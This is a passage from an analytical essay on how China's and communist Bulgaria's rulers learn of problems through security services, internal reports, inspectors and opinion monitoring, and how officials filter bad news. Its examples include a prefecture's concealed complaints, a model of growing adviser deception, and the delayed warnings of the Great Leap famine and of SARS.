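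Separate inspectors handle accidents, and technical faults are clearly within their remit. In April 2026, 24 teams under the State Council's work safety commission began quarterly visits to key areas, according to GMT8 Press' *The quarterly official launch of the central safety production inspection and patrol* (2026). They were to concentrate on the typical accidents and major safety incidents of the year so far, so they start from harm that has already happened, although what they learn may prevent later accidents.

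### What the security services collect

Dimitrov describes state security, the party and the internal press as communist rulers' three main sources of information. In *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, an interview with Marquis, he adds that the party collects its own information and also receives what the other two collect. He says that classified journalism exists only in communist dictatorships, whereas all dictatorships have a secret police.

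Security services mainly gather information that people did not choose to give. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that this work in China still depends heavily on people, such as local police, party organisations and recruited informants, and that cameras and software have extended their reach without replacing them. Pei also stresses that the party divides the work among several agencies so that none becomes too powerful.

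The system seems to be good at spotting unrest. Dimitrov and Zhu Zhang analysed 65,000 Chinese protests from 2013 to 2016 and found police at most of them. The police used force in over 10% of cases and otherwise mostly urged people to go home. Dimitrov suspects that the police prevented many more protests by monitoring organisers' messages and movements, but the number can't be determined from the records.

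Rulers also want information that people volunteer, above all complaints. Dimitrov found officials in both Bulgaria and China who regarded a large number of complaints as good news. In CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), the interviewer recalls a Bulgarian administrator who remarked, when complaints dried up, that either the government had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted it.

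Bulgarian officials trusted opinion polls less. A former employee of the state's polling centre told Dimitrov that the centre used to report 90 to 92% agreement with official policy, and that both the pollsters and the leaders knew this couldn't be true.

In China, the rate of petitioning was still falling when Dimitrov spoke to Marquis in 2023, even though most petitions now arrive online and take very little effort to send. He attributes the decline to the government seldom responding. If he is right, China is losing some of its most reliable information, and more surveillance would be a poor replacement.

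Complaints and surveillance have a further weakness when the failure is technical. People complain only when they know something has gone wrong. A tenant knows that the roof leaks, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a faulty program may assume the bank made an ordinary decision. Surveillance might pick up two engineers discussing the fault, but the officer reading their messages is looking for disloyalty and may not understand the discussion.

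Dimitrov also found that communist governments gradually lost interest in isolated rumours because they didn't know what to do with them. They preferred to look for trends across many complaints. That makes sense for housing, where a thousand complaints matter more than one. But warnings about machinery often begin with a single engineer, and an office that waits for a trend could easily fail to act until after an accident.

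Security services do sometimes notice technical faults. The Soviet KGB, for example, reported on defects at nuclear power stations. Chinese police now have a more direct reason to look at software. Rules that took effect on 1 October 2026 govern police inspections of how network operators and data processors meet their security obligations (Mok, 2026, *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security*). The rules bring algorithms more explicitly within these inspections, according to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026). An officer checking an algorithm for security could find a malfunction long before it caused a protest or a scandal.

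### The reports that Zhivkov's rivals read

In Bulgaria, Dimitrov could follow a communist information system from beginning to end. The country also had no Soviet troops stationed there, so the country's rulers could not count on them for protection if they misjudged the public mood.

They didn't misjudge it. The security services whose reports emboldened the plotters also kept Todor Zhivkov, the party leader, well informed. Matovski notes that he even knew members of his Politburo were behind the plot.

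Dimitrov told CACR that insiders across eastern Europe planned such coups in the summer of 1989, after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests. They concluded that force would not keep them in power for long because people were no longer afraid enough. They hoped that replacing the leader and making modest changes would keep the party in office. In Bulgaria, they removed Zhivkov that November.

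By doing their job well, the security services helped to bring down the man they worked for. A secret report informs all its permitted readers, including those who want the ruler's job. A cautious ruler might therefore restrict the most alarming reports to a very small circle, depriving other officials of warnings they may need. News of a cracked dam is less useful to a plotter than news that the public has turned against the leader, although it becomes more useful if the leader championed the dam.

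Nobody could quickly repair the Bulgarian economy, even if the country's leaders knew how much discontent it caused. Technical failures are often easier to stop, because an engineer can shut down a reactor or withdraw software.

### How officials read the internet

Documents leaked from Jiujiang in 2014 show how opinion monitoring, or *yuqing*, works. According to Dimitrov, Xinhua ran a system covering more than 700 print publications, over 300 major websites and over 300 discussion forums. Staff searched it by keyword for material about a particular place. They could then score each item as positive, neutral or negative, and highlight the negative ones.

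The leak also included a weekly bulletin that Xinhua produced for party and government readers across the country. It covered official accounts on Weibo (a Chinese service similar to Twitter), celebrity posts, leading news stories, the most common searches, and the most popular pictures, cartoons and videos. Dimitrov thinks this bulletin was the leadership's main guide to the Chinese internet.

Such a system is good at finding out what people are angry about, but less good at judging whether they are right or how much it matters. If it sorts posts by tone alone, a furious post about parking counts as negative, while an engineer's sober description of a dangerous software fault could well count as neutral and never be highlighted. Keyword searches can also miss important posts because they find only what somebody thought to look for. A search for Jiujiang would probably miss a post about a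 fault in a product used all over China, including in Jiujiang.

Officials can buy this kind of reporting. Dimitrov notes that reports for officials at different levels have multiplied, and cites *Intelligence for Sale*, a 2020 study of the market by Tao Wu and Bixiao He. Competition may well make the reports faster and clearer, but suppliers also have to give customers what they want. A local propaganda department mainly wants to know about criticism it may have to answer or suppress, so it has little reason to pay extra for news of a malfunction that nobody is complaining about.

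### Do the channels check one another?

Party inspectors check, to some extent, the bodies that run other closed channels. The 36 bodies that central teams inspected in 2026 included the police ministry, the party commission that oversees the police and courts, and the national petitions office, according to Asia Society. If petition officials were burying complaints, or the police were hiding trouble, the inspectors had a chance to hear about it from the staff. Other inspectors check whether officials' figures are honest. When a team from the statistics bureau arrived at the securities regulator in May 2026, the team's leader admitted that violations persisted in some places and fields, China Information News (2026) reported.

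The channels also gather information in different ways. Inspectors read minutes that aren't available online, and informants hear conversations that nobody minuted. Even the opinion monitors see more than the censored mainland internet, because Xinhua's system took in publications from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. A scandal that mainland editors could not print might appear in a Jiujiang official's weekly digest if a Taiwanese newspaper had covered it.

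But these channels are less independent than their number suggests, because they can draw on the same sources. Inspectors begin with briefings from the offices that handle propaganda, policing and petitions, so they may start with the same picture those offices have already reported upward. Opinion monitors who rely on mainland sources can collect only what editors published and users dared to post, and they may miss whatever censors deleted first. If one citizen writes to the petitions office, calls the inspectors and posts online about the same complaint, leaders may receive three reports and think they came from three people.

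The channels also belong to the same few institutions. Asia Society's *Security* (2024) explains that in Chinese politics, the police, the intelligence services and the discipline bodies are together called "the knife", alongside "the gun" of the military and "the pen" of propaganda. All of them answer to Xi. An agency that has fallen out with a provincial governor may be glad to report the governor's mistakes, which is a useful check, but no agency has the same incentive to report that one of Xi's favoured projects is failing.

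This arrangement is well suited to finding corruption. A corrupt official leaves behind bank records, jealous colleagues and people who had to pay bribes, and several agencies have orders to look for them. A technical fault may leave nothing for these agencies to find until it hurts someone. At that point the police may see a crowd, the opinion monitors a burst of negative posts, and the safety inspectors an accident. They would all report the consequences, and someone with technical knowledge would still have to work out the cause.

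In April 2026, China's reporting centres and websites handled 16.861 million reports from the public of illegal or harmful content, such as pornography, gambling and rumours, according to GMT8 Press' *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration's own centre handled 453,000 of these and local offices another 487,000. Websites handled the remaining 94% or so, so a user who reported harmful output from a platform's own AI system would most likely be reporting it to the company that runs it.

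## What happens to bad news on its way up?

Reporters, inspectors and opinion monitors often have good reason to keep quiet about what they find. The dozen insiders Kang interviewed for an October 2022 article described frightened writers, local officials who block reports, bribery, and a growing reliance on an already censored internet.

### Fear, obstruction and gold

After taking power in 2012, Xi began an anti-corruption campaign that jailed some of his rivals. Reporters have since become more cautious, even in memos the public never sees. One Xinhua journalist was famous for internal reports that helped bring down a senior executive at a state company. A close associate told Kang that this journalist can no longer publish because the risks are too great. Secrecy doesn't protect the author of an internal report, because the officials who read it can punish the author.

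The people who talk to reporters are nervous too. One current and one former state media journalist said that electronic surveillance has made it harder for people to share sensitive information. So the surveillance that lets the authorities collect information without people's consent also reduces how much people volunteer.

Local officials can go to extreme lengths to keep bad news from their superiors, as the attack on the Hebei Television team shows. They can also befriend reporters. When Xi governed Fujian province, he cultivated reporters from Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, whose reports to Beijing could affect his career. Alfred Wu, a former reporter who met him there, recalls that he was always socialising with journalists. Any ambitious governor would have good reason to do the same, and a reporter may find it harder to file a damaging report about a friend.

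These problems are much older than the party. *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing* (Miao, Noe and Yan, 2024) studies the confidential memorials that senior local officials sent to the emperor in Qing China, focusing on those about natural disasters. It treats reporting as a strategic decision in which an official who exposed a colleague risked retaliation, while one who kept quiet could share in the gains.

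Officials can also pay reporters to keep quiet. After an accident killed 38 people at a mine in Shanxi, in northern China, officials gave reporters cash and gold ingots to cover it up. Bribery may do more damage than fear, because a head office with a reporter in the area will tend to assume that nothing is wrong if it hears nothing. Officials and businesspeople have also used internal reports to lobby for their own interests.

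According to Kang, Xi's campaign has reined in corruption. That should make such bribes rarer, but the campaign has also left many low-level officials unwilling to act without clear permission from above. Such officials probably won't take gold to hide an accident, but they may not report one unprompted either.

### The adviser who published instead

A writer at a think tank or university may need a superior's approval before sending an internal report to anyone. In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government adviser Hu Wei wrote an essay arguing that China should distance itself from Russia. *Possible Outcomes of the Russo-Ukrainian War and China's Choice* (Hu, 2022) appeared publicly, in the Chinese-language edition of the website US-China Perception Monitor.

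Zhao Tong of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told Kang that Hu went public because he worried that his bosses would not approve an internal report. Zhao said Hu thought a public essay might catch the attention of senior officials even if censors removed it. More than 100,000 people viewed the essay online, and censors blocked it within hours.

Hart writes in *Chinese Assessments of the War in Ukraine, 2 Years on* that Beijing has "roundly rejected" Hu's recommendation. The leaders may have understood his argument and disagreed, so the rejection doesn't prove that they never heard it. A year later the same website carried a follow-up essay, apparently also by Hu, so the episode does not seem to have silenced him.

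This adviser, who had official standing, thought he had a better chance in public than in an internal report, where people are supposed to be franker. This is only one case, and Zhao's account of the adviser's reasoning is second-hand. But Kang also found that many Chinese foreign-policy experts privately disagreed with the official line on the war and believed that nobody was passing this range of opinion on to the leaders.

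### An internet that censors have already edited

Internal reports used to be one of the few ways for officials to learn what ordinary people thought. Then the internet "handed everyone their own microphone", as the *People's Daily* put it, and the writers of internal reports struggled to keep up. Under Xi, the government invested in data analysis to follow online opinion. It also put millions of censors to work and launched a campaign against "online rumours". One of the first people it detained was an investigative journalist who had accused an official of corruption.

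Writers of internal reports now draw heavily on the same internet that censors delete posts from. Because censors choose what to delete, the posts that remain can mislead an analyst. Random deletion would matter much less, since the rest would still give a fair picture. In a research review, *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2026) describes how selective deletion leaves gaps in the public record that suit the regime. One of her examples is China's open database of court judgments, from which officials have removed certain criminal cases.

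Newspapers also underreport some bad news. For *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, Zhuang (2022) collected a large set of articles on the national anti-corruption campaign. Local papers gave less coverage to scandals involving senior officials from their own province, even though readers were more interested in them. The difference was larger when the official was well connected, and when the paper did not depend on advertising. An analyst in Beijing who relied on a province's own newspapers would therefore learn least about corruption among its most powerful officials.

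Kang argues that as controls on public information tighten, leaders need internal reports more, but reliable material for those reports becomes harder to find.

### What one prefecture left out

Interviews can show that officials hold back bad news, but not how much. Measuring that requires knowing both what an office learned and what it passed on. For *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) had both, from the leaked emails of the propaganda department in what they call J. Prefecture. The emails appear to come from the same leak as Dimitrov's bulletins from Jiujiang.

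The department's job was to monitor online complaints and report them to the provincial propaganda department, one level up. But the prefecture's leaders, not the province's, decided whether the department's head would be promoted, and those leaders were the people the department was supposed to watch for misconduct.

The archive contained 2,768 emails from May 2012 to December 2014. Among them Pan and Chen found 643 reports on online opinion. They concentrated on January to November 2014, when the emails were most plentiful, and after removing duplicates they had 1,412 complaints. Some of the reports went to the province, with a subject line asking provincial leaders to inspect them. Others stayed inside the prefecture. Comparing the two sets gives the following picture:

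| Type of complaint | Number collected | Number that went to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

A county had "ties" if at least two members of the prefecture's top party committee had been born or had worked there. In counties without ties, the department reported misconduct slightly more often than it reported complaints in general. It was less likely to report misconduct when the accused were its bosses or people close to them.

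For example, the department told the province about an allegation that police in one county had tortured suspects and kept them without water for about 30 hours. It did not pass on a complaint that officers in another county had beaten citizens for fun outside a building during a provincial conference there on petitions and social stability.

The department might have held back complaints for innocent reasons, because they were trivial or hearsay, because the province would hear about them anyway, or because they were outside the province's responsibilities. Pan and Chen coded the complaints for each of these possibilities and controlled for them in a regression. A complaint about the prefecture's own wrongdoing was still about 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up. A complaint about wrongdoing in a county with ties was 11 points less likely to be passed up than one about a county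 without ties, but this result passes only a lenient test of statistical significance.

In the regression, the angriest complaints were also much less likely to be passed upward than the mildest, and complaints affecting many people were less likely to be passed upward than those affecting one person or household. A province would want roughly the opposite from a warning system. I consider these results suggestive at most, because the software that scored the tone was trained on film reviews, and only about 5% of the complaints concerned a single person or household.

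The department did almost all of this without lying. About 84% of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, so anyone in the provincial government could have found them, but the department left them out of what it sent. An office that reports regularly and truthfully, but incompletely, is obeying the letter of its instructions, and its superiors will find it harder to punish than one that invents figures. By December 2016 the national anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of the prefecture's leaders, and its party secretary had been promoted to the province's top committee.

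The study covers only one prefecture's emails from one year. The province may have learned about some of the missing complaints by telephone or from the police. Pan and Chen reply that other sources should have made concealment riskier, so it is significant that they still found it. They also checked 54 prefectures across China and found that leaders in 45 had similar career incentives. The propaganda department had no duty to investigate the accusations, so the study does not establish that they were true.

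### How deception builds up

J. Prefecture gives a snapshot. The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze (2024) asks how such distortion develops over years, in a paper that shares the title *The Dictator's Dilemma* with Wintrobe's work. He imagines a ruler who has a plan, such as a target for steel production, and who knows only what advisers report. The model consists of two equations:

dv = α(−v + e) dt + σ dW

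de = −k g(e, v) dt

Here v is the true deviation from the plan, which is negative for a shortfall. The advisers' accumulated deception is e, which is also negative when they hide a shortfall. The ruler sees v − e. If the plan calls for 100 tons of steel and the mills produce 90, v is −10. If the advisers hide 8 tons of the shortfall, e is −8 and the ruler sees a shortfall of only 2 tons.

The first equation describes how the ruler responds. The constant α is the speed of correction, and σ dW stands for random shocks such as bad weather or a jump in prices. With honest advisers, e is zero, the ruler sees the whole shortfall, and production returns to the plan after each shock. With e at −8, the ruler stops correcting once production reaches 92 tons, because the reports then show 100.

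The second equation describes how the deception grows. The constant k sets its pace, and the function g is never negative. In the simplest case, g equals the size of the true deviation, so advisers add to the deception faster when things are going badly. Suppose they now hide 9 tons instead of 8. The reports show output of 92 tons as 101, so the ruler moves some money and workers elsewhere, and output slips to 91. The reports then show 100 again, but the advisers have more to hide.

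Both the shortfall and the deception therefore keep growing, while the difference between them stays small. With the paper's values (α of 0.5 and k of 0.05 per month), the shortfall at first doubles roughly every 15 months. When the mills are 20 tons short, the ruler sees a surplus of about 2. The growth doesn't stop, but it slows later because advisers have to be more careful as their story becomes less believable.

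In Putkaradze's simulations, a new ruler does well at first because the advisers haven't started lying yet. The deviation shrinks about tenfold in the first year, but after 150 months it is typically several times larger than at the start. Harsher control helps only a little, as making α ten times larger roughly halves the damage. It doesn't help if the ruler also takes account of how fast the reported figures are changing and of their past total.

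However, Putkaradze chose k by assuming that a government's information goes bad in about eight to ten years, because democracies tend to change their leaders after that long. The model therefore can't serve as evidence that dictatorships go wrong on that timetable.

### Why more advisers don't help

A ruler who distrusts one adviser might average the reports of ten. This works when their errors are independent, because high and low guesses tend to cancel out. In the model, though, all ten have the same reason to hide a shortfall, so averaging leaves the bias in place. Putkaradze found that the advisers' stories drifted far apart over time, yet their average stayed close to the true deviation, so the ruler still saw little wrong. When the advisers could talk to one another, they formed clusters with a shared story, and control decayed as before.

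He did not test an adviser with different incentives, but the equations imply that one completely honest adviser among ten with equal weight would slow the decay by about a tenth. Internal reporters and inspectors could have more effect than this suggests, because the ruler in the model only takes averages, whereas a real ruler who got nine reassuring reports and one alarming one could send someone to investigate.

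The whole result depends on the assumption that deception never shrinks. Putkaradze defends this by arguing that if an adviser who has been hiding an 8-ton shortfall suddenly becomes honest, the ruler sees production collapse for no apparent reason. The adviser can't explain the collapse without admitting to earlier lies and will look incompetent at best, so it is safer to keep lying.

He then relaxed the assumption by letting advisers quietly reduce the deception while the true shortfall was still small enough for the correction to pass as an ordinary fluctuation. Many of the simulated regimes now stayed stable for decades, but others still failed, especially when several large shocks came close together. In practice, then, stability depends a great deal on whether an official can correct an old report without being ruined by it.

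The paper also assumes, with less discussion, that the ruler eases off whenever the reports show a surplus, which lowers production. A government short of money might well do that, but one that treated every surplus as a reason to raise the target would not.

Putkaradze also fitted the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, using the gap between official figures and lower Western estimates. The fit looks reasonable but is a weak test, because he adjusted two parameters of the main curve to match a short data series. He also treated the official output figures as the plan, although they were themselves part of the deception.

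### Has internal reporting declined under Xi?

China's leaders plainly see a lot of bad news, unlike the ruler in the model, who ends up seeing almost none. Dimitrov argues that internal publications still bring them negative information under Xi, including news of popular dissatisfaction. The Jiujiang bulletins, with their highlighted negative items, date from October 2014, almost two years after Xi took over. In 2023 and 2024, academics were still telling Dimitrov about the rewards for internal reports.

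His counts of leaders' written instructions can't settle the matter, because they end in 2011, before Xi came to power. He cites a later Xinhua yearbook as evidence of further growth after 2011 but gives no figure.

Kang's interviewees describe a system in which frank reporting is difficult. The political scientist Dali Yang told him that powerful leaders "become hostages", living in cocoons that protect them but also keep out information they need. The interviews are more recent than most of Dimitrov's documents and deal directly with what people dare to write. But a dozen people are a small sample of a very large system, and those with complaints may have been more willing to talk to a foreign news agency.

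The two accounts can be reconciled. In eleven months of 2014, J. Prefecture sent its province 590 complaints, 156 of which accused officials of wrongdoing. A provincial leader reading them would have seen plenty of bad news but couldn't have known from the reports that 61 accusations against the prefecture itself were missing. Similarly, the number of negative reports could hold steady or even rise under Xi while the most sensitive subjects dropped out.

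On the evidence so far, Dimitrov is probably right that the system survives and that leaders use it. But the interviews suggest that it has become worse at informing them when their own policies are mistaken. Local officials don't need to block reports of that kind, because the people who would write them may never do so.

### Why some rulers let newspapers do the work

If officials filter what they send up, a ruler could let journalists publish some of what they leave out. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) argue in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* that all dictators dislike free media, but many tolerate a partly free press because they can learn from it which officials are doing their jobs badly. They reason that a ruler without oil depends on a working economy, and so has more reason to accept the risk of a freer press than one who lives off oil and can put up with incompetent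 officials. In their data, countries with more oil have less free media, particularly when they are not democracies.

*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) applies similar reasoning to China. Investigative reports on low-level officials help the central government discipline them. But if newspapers reported every grievance, discontented people would learn how many others felt the same way, and might revolt together. The government's best course can be to allow some critical reporting and adjust the amount to the level of social tension.

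*Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009), an early draft of the model, describes a government that sets a ceiling on bad news and lets journalists report freely until they reach it. Suppose the ceiling is 10 scandals. If there are 6, the public reads about all of them. If there are 30, it reads about 10 and can't tell whether the true number is 10 or 100. The government can punish the officials whom journalists exposed, while potential rebels remain unsure of their strength.

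But then the government doesn't know the true number either, and can't identify the other 20 officials. This sort of censorship also hides the most when conditions are worst, which is when a ruler would most want to know about them. In the published version of the model, a flood of information the government can't control, such as the internet brought, may also lead it to restrict the press more. That fits what Kang reports about Xi's response to the internet.

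Journalists in China do still expose low-level officials, the sort of target that Lorentzen's theory predicts. Lingua Sinica describes an investigation by the newspaper *Southern Weekly* into the leaders of a township, one of the lowest levels of government. It found illegal banquets, gambling inside the police station and pressure on a subordinate to file false expense claims. Official spending at four local restaurants had risen from 70,000 yuan in 2022 to nearly 200,000 in 2023.

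Dimitrov doubts that the government needs newspapers for this purpose, since it already has so many closed sources. He thinks investigative reporting may do more to make the government look accountable. His example is the cooking-oil story of July 2024, which he thinks officials most likely placed in the *Beijing News* after learning about the tankers through internal reports.

The newspaper called the practice an open secret, but the Politburo doesn't necessarily know what all truck drivers know, so the story could have told leaders something new. The arrests, penalties and draft rules all came in the two months after it was published. If Dimitrov is right that leaders had already known for months or years, either the internal reports had not been enough to make anyone act, or officials had been waiting until acting would win them public credit. In both cases, people kept buying the oil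 in the meantime.

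## Did closed channels give warning of famine and epidemics?

In a famine or an epidemic, a delay like the one over the cooking oil can kill many people. Researchers and reporters have pieced together what officials knew, and when, in four Chinese disasters: the famine of 1959 to 1961, the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, the contaminated baby milk of 2008, and the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan.

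A warning in a closed channel can fail in three ways. It may never reach anyone with the power to act, leaders may ignore it, or they may take it seriously without telling the people at risk. These failures need different remedies, because more honest reporting from below does not stop leaders from ignoring the reports or acting on them in secret.

### The famine in the internal bulletin

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The party moved farmers into large communes and sent millions of them to make steel. Local officials competed to report record harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the claimed record for rice yields from July 1958 to September, when it reached the equivalent of about 450 tonnes per hectare, compared with perhaps ten for a good modern field.

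Meanwhile, *Neibu cankao* was reporting famine, as Dimitrov's coding of the bulletin shows. In *大饑荒形成過程中的體制失敗*, a study of why the government failed to stop the famine, the population researcher Li Ruojian (2008) reproduces an item of 10 January 1959 that gives figures for oedema, the swelling that comes with severe malnutrition. In Yunnan, in the south-west, 534,000 people had suffered from it between February and October 1958, and 45,000 had died. Four prefectures in Henan, in central China, had 152,000 cases and 7,465 deaths in the last four months of 1958. The item also gives figures for Sichuan, Gansu, Shandong and Hunan.

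Li thinks these numbers understate the hunger but were more than enough to show an emergency. Fan and colleagues estimate that up to a million people had died of the famine by then, and that about 16 million more died in the next three years. So officials did learn about deaths early through internal reports.

News of the hunger also reached Beijing through other closed channels. In April 1958 the party's General Office circulated a summary of telephone reports that described hunger in 16 provinces and regions, according to *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, Bernstein's (2013) review of a collection of archival documents. That winter 13,000 people left Guantao, a county in Shandong, to beg for food. Many crossed into Hebei, whose officials told Beijing. A former soldier from the county also petitioned the central authorities. In January 1959 the State Council sent a team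 to investigate, and the Central Committee circulated the findings to every commune in the country. This warning probably got through so easily because Hebei's officials had no reason to protect Shandong's.

Yunnan shows how much harder it was for officials to report hunger in their own province. Provincial health investigators attributed the swelling first to beriberi, then to the after-effects of influenza, then to inflamed nerves. At least some of them knew that the cause was lack of food. A doctor on the second team, whom the party had already labelled a "rightist", privately told a deputy head of the health department. The deputy head led the third investigation himself, then had someone else present the false diagnosis.

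Even so, Beijing learned the truth that summer. On 27 July 1958 Yunnan's party committee reported more than 140,000 cases and over 26,000 deaths, and named malnutrition as the cause. In November, after the committee had sent in a self-criticism, Mao said he hoped Yunnan had learned its lesson and acquired an "immunity" to such mistakes. Yunnan's death rate fell a little in 1959 and then rose in 1960 to its highest level of the famine.

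### Why policy did not turn in time

Mao took the early warnings seriously. Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), describes how Mao condemned officials in late 1958 for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food. He also recognised that the party's campaigns against "rightists" had driven officials to treat peasants this way. In spring 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starving. That April he wrote to officials at every level, down to the leaders of village work teams, telling them not to lie and admitting that pressure from above produced many of the lies. Sichuan's leaders passed the letter down with advice not to change course too sharply.

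Mao still would not give up the Great Leap itself. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it at a party meeting at Lushan. Mao turned on Peng and began a new, harsher campaign against rightists.

Two provincial leaders spoke up at about the same time, and both were denounced. On 15 July, Huo Weide, a party secretary in Gansu, in the north-west, chaired a meeting that sent Beijing a report of 96,000 oedema cases and more than 2,200 deaths. The party declared Huo and many colleagues an anti-party clique. In Anhui, in the east, Zhang Kaifan let villagers eat at home again and farm their own plots, and Mao denounced him by name within two months. Neither man had been at Lushan. Li thinks Mao might have accepted the same reports at the beginning of the year. Gansu and Anhui later suffered some of the country's heaviest losses.

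Fewer officials now dared to report the famine, and some stopped others from reporting it. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, the authorities stopped more than 12,000 letters about the famine by ordering post offices to hold them back. In one village where 20 of the 23 party members had starved to death, the remaining three wrote a letter in blood to the provincial committee. Its secretary-general kept the letter and ordered an investigation of the writers. Bernstein counts six cases in the archival collection in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial leaders.

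Some people from Xinyang, including veteran revolutionaries, got word to Beijing anyway. In February 1960 the party's discipline body sent two department heads to investigate. By May they had concluded that 700,000 people had died, according to O'Neill in *'Xinyang was not the only place'*, and Henan's party chief later admitted to more than a million deaths. Mao did not receive a report on Xinyang until October. Within a month investigators were travelling to the provinces to count the dead, and by early 1961 the government had abandoned the main policies of the Great Leap and was importing grain, as the London Review of Books' *Tombstone* recounts.

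The relief worked quickly. China imported 5.81 million tons of grain in 1961, up from 66,000 tons in 1960. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to about 2 million in 1961, although the countryside had even less grain per person than the year before.

### How much did Beijing know?

Historians disagree about what the top leaders knew between Lushan and October 1960. Fan and colleagues think they were largely unaware of the famine. They test this by looking at what each level of government did with grain. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send away, while provincial officials decided how much of what they had collected to sell back to hungry villages. A government that knew about the famine and wanted to stop it should have moved grain towards the worst-hit places.

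In data for 1954 to 1966, provinces with more severe famine were selling more grain back to their villages by 1959, but Beijing did not start taking less grain from those provinces until 1961. In 1959 it also exported 4.16 million tons of grain, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s, and allowed the area sown with grain to shrink by about 10%. These decisions suggest that the government did not know its people were starving.

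The leaders realised that the harvest figures were inflated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for this in giving Mao an estimate of 425 million tons, with a guaranteed minimum of 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million.

I find the evidence from grain shipments less convincing than it first looks, because it assumes that leaders who knew of starvation would have sent food. In spring 1961 Liao Zhigao, a senior party secretary in Sichuan, told Premier Zhou Enlai frankly how bad the famine there was. By Liao's account, which Li cites, Zhou ordered more grain out of Sichuan anyway. Shanghai had only a few days' supply left, and Zhou feared that deaths there would damage China's reputation abroad. A researcher who looked only at the shipment would wrongly conclude that Zhou didn't know about the famine.

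Fan and colleagues also argue that Beijing had no other way to check systematically what provincial officials told it. The January 1959 bulletin is hard to reconcile with this claim, although a few columns of figures are not a systematic check. The historian Frank Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports from the countryside and knew what was happening. Bernstein argues that Mao had learned in 1958 how much harm such policies did and wilfully ignored the lesson.

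It seems most plausible to me, as Li argues, that the leaders knew there was a famine but not necessarily how bad it was. Their ignorance was partly their own doing, because they had punished the people who could have told them.

The same government had coped well with earlier disasters. When the Yangtze and Huai rivers flooded in 1954, Beijing cut the grain it collected from Hubei province from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent in 450,000 tons from elsewhere. It gave similar help after floods in 1956. Officials could safely report a flood because doing so did not mean criticising Mao's policies.

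The press never told the public about the famine while it was happening. Villagers saw their neighbours dying, but the newspapers were full of miraculous harvests. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that China lacked the independent press and political opposition that would have spread the news, and that even the government did not know what was happening. Li accepts most of this but does not accept that the government was uninformed. If Li is right, the press could have helped by putting pressure on leaders who already knew.

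In Fan and colleagues' survey, estimates of the total death toll range from 16 to 30 million. Nobody can say exactly how many of these deaths earlier relief would have prevented, but China exported nearly 7 million tons of grain in 1959 and 1960, enough to feed about 34 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

### SARS and the report that nobody could open

The first known patient with SARS, a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown virus, fell ill in Guangdong in mid-November 2002. Doctors noticed the disease fairly quickly. A team of experts examined cases in the city of Heyuan on 2 January 2003 and decided that a virus was responsible. The Ministry of Health had its own experts in the province by 20 January. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang, who reconstructs these events in *Learning from SARS* (Institute of Medicine, 2004), thinks the health system responded relatively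 well at first.

On 27 January the experts sent a report to the provincial health bureau and marked it top secret. Only the province's top health officials could open it, and none was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most of their staff were away for the Chinese New Year.

The report was also less alarming than its classification suggests. It did not mention that the disease seemed very contagious or call for strict precautions, so faster delivery alone would not have protected health workers. By the end of February, they made up nearly half of the 900 patients in Guangzhou, the provincial capital.

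The classification did more harm outside Guangdong, because it stopped the province's health officials from discussing the disease with their counterparts in Hong Kong or elsewhere in China. The ministry informed provincial health bureaus of the outbreak around 7 February, but the details don't seem to have reached the wards. When the 301 military hospital in Beijing admitted northern China's first patient on 2 March, its doctors had little information about the disease. An epidemic soon broke out in Hong Kong, and travellers carried the virus from there to other countries.

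Under the state secrets rules, any outbreak of infectious disease was secret until the ministry or a body it had authorised announced it. A doctor or journalist who spoke first risked prosecution. Some people thought this reasonable. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* quotes a Shanghai specialist in epidemic diseases who was willing to keep a few deaths secret for social stability.

But secrecy didn't keep people calm. By 8 February, residents of Guangzhou were sending text messages about a "deadly flu". Two days later an official notice in the local media confirmed the disease and recommended vinegar fumes as a disinfectant, and some cities sold out of vinegar. So official news can cause a panic too, although in this case rumours had already frightened people and the notice's advice was not very good.

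Guangdong's officials announced 305 cases at press conferences on 11 February. Guangzhou's government declared the same day that the illness was under control. On 23 February, after some reports questioned the government's response, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage. The national legislature was about to hold its annual meeting in Beijing, and officials did not want any disturbance.

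By then the reporting was failing in the capital too. Beijing's city government hid the scale of its outbreak from the party leadership. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April the State Council, relying on a briefing from the ministry, declared SARS under effective control.

### Jiang Yanyong and the April reversal

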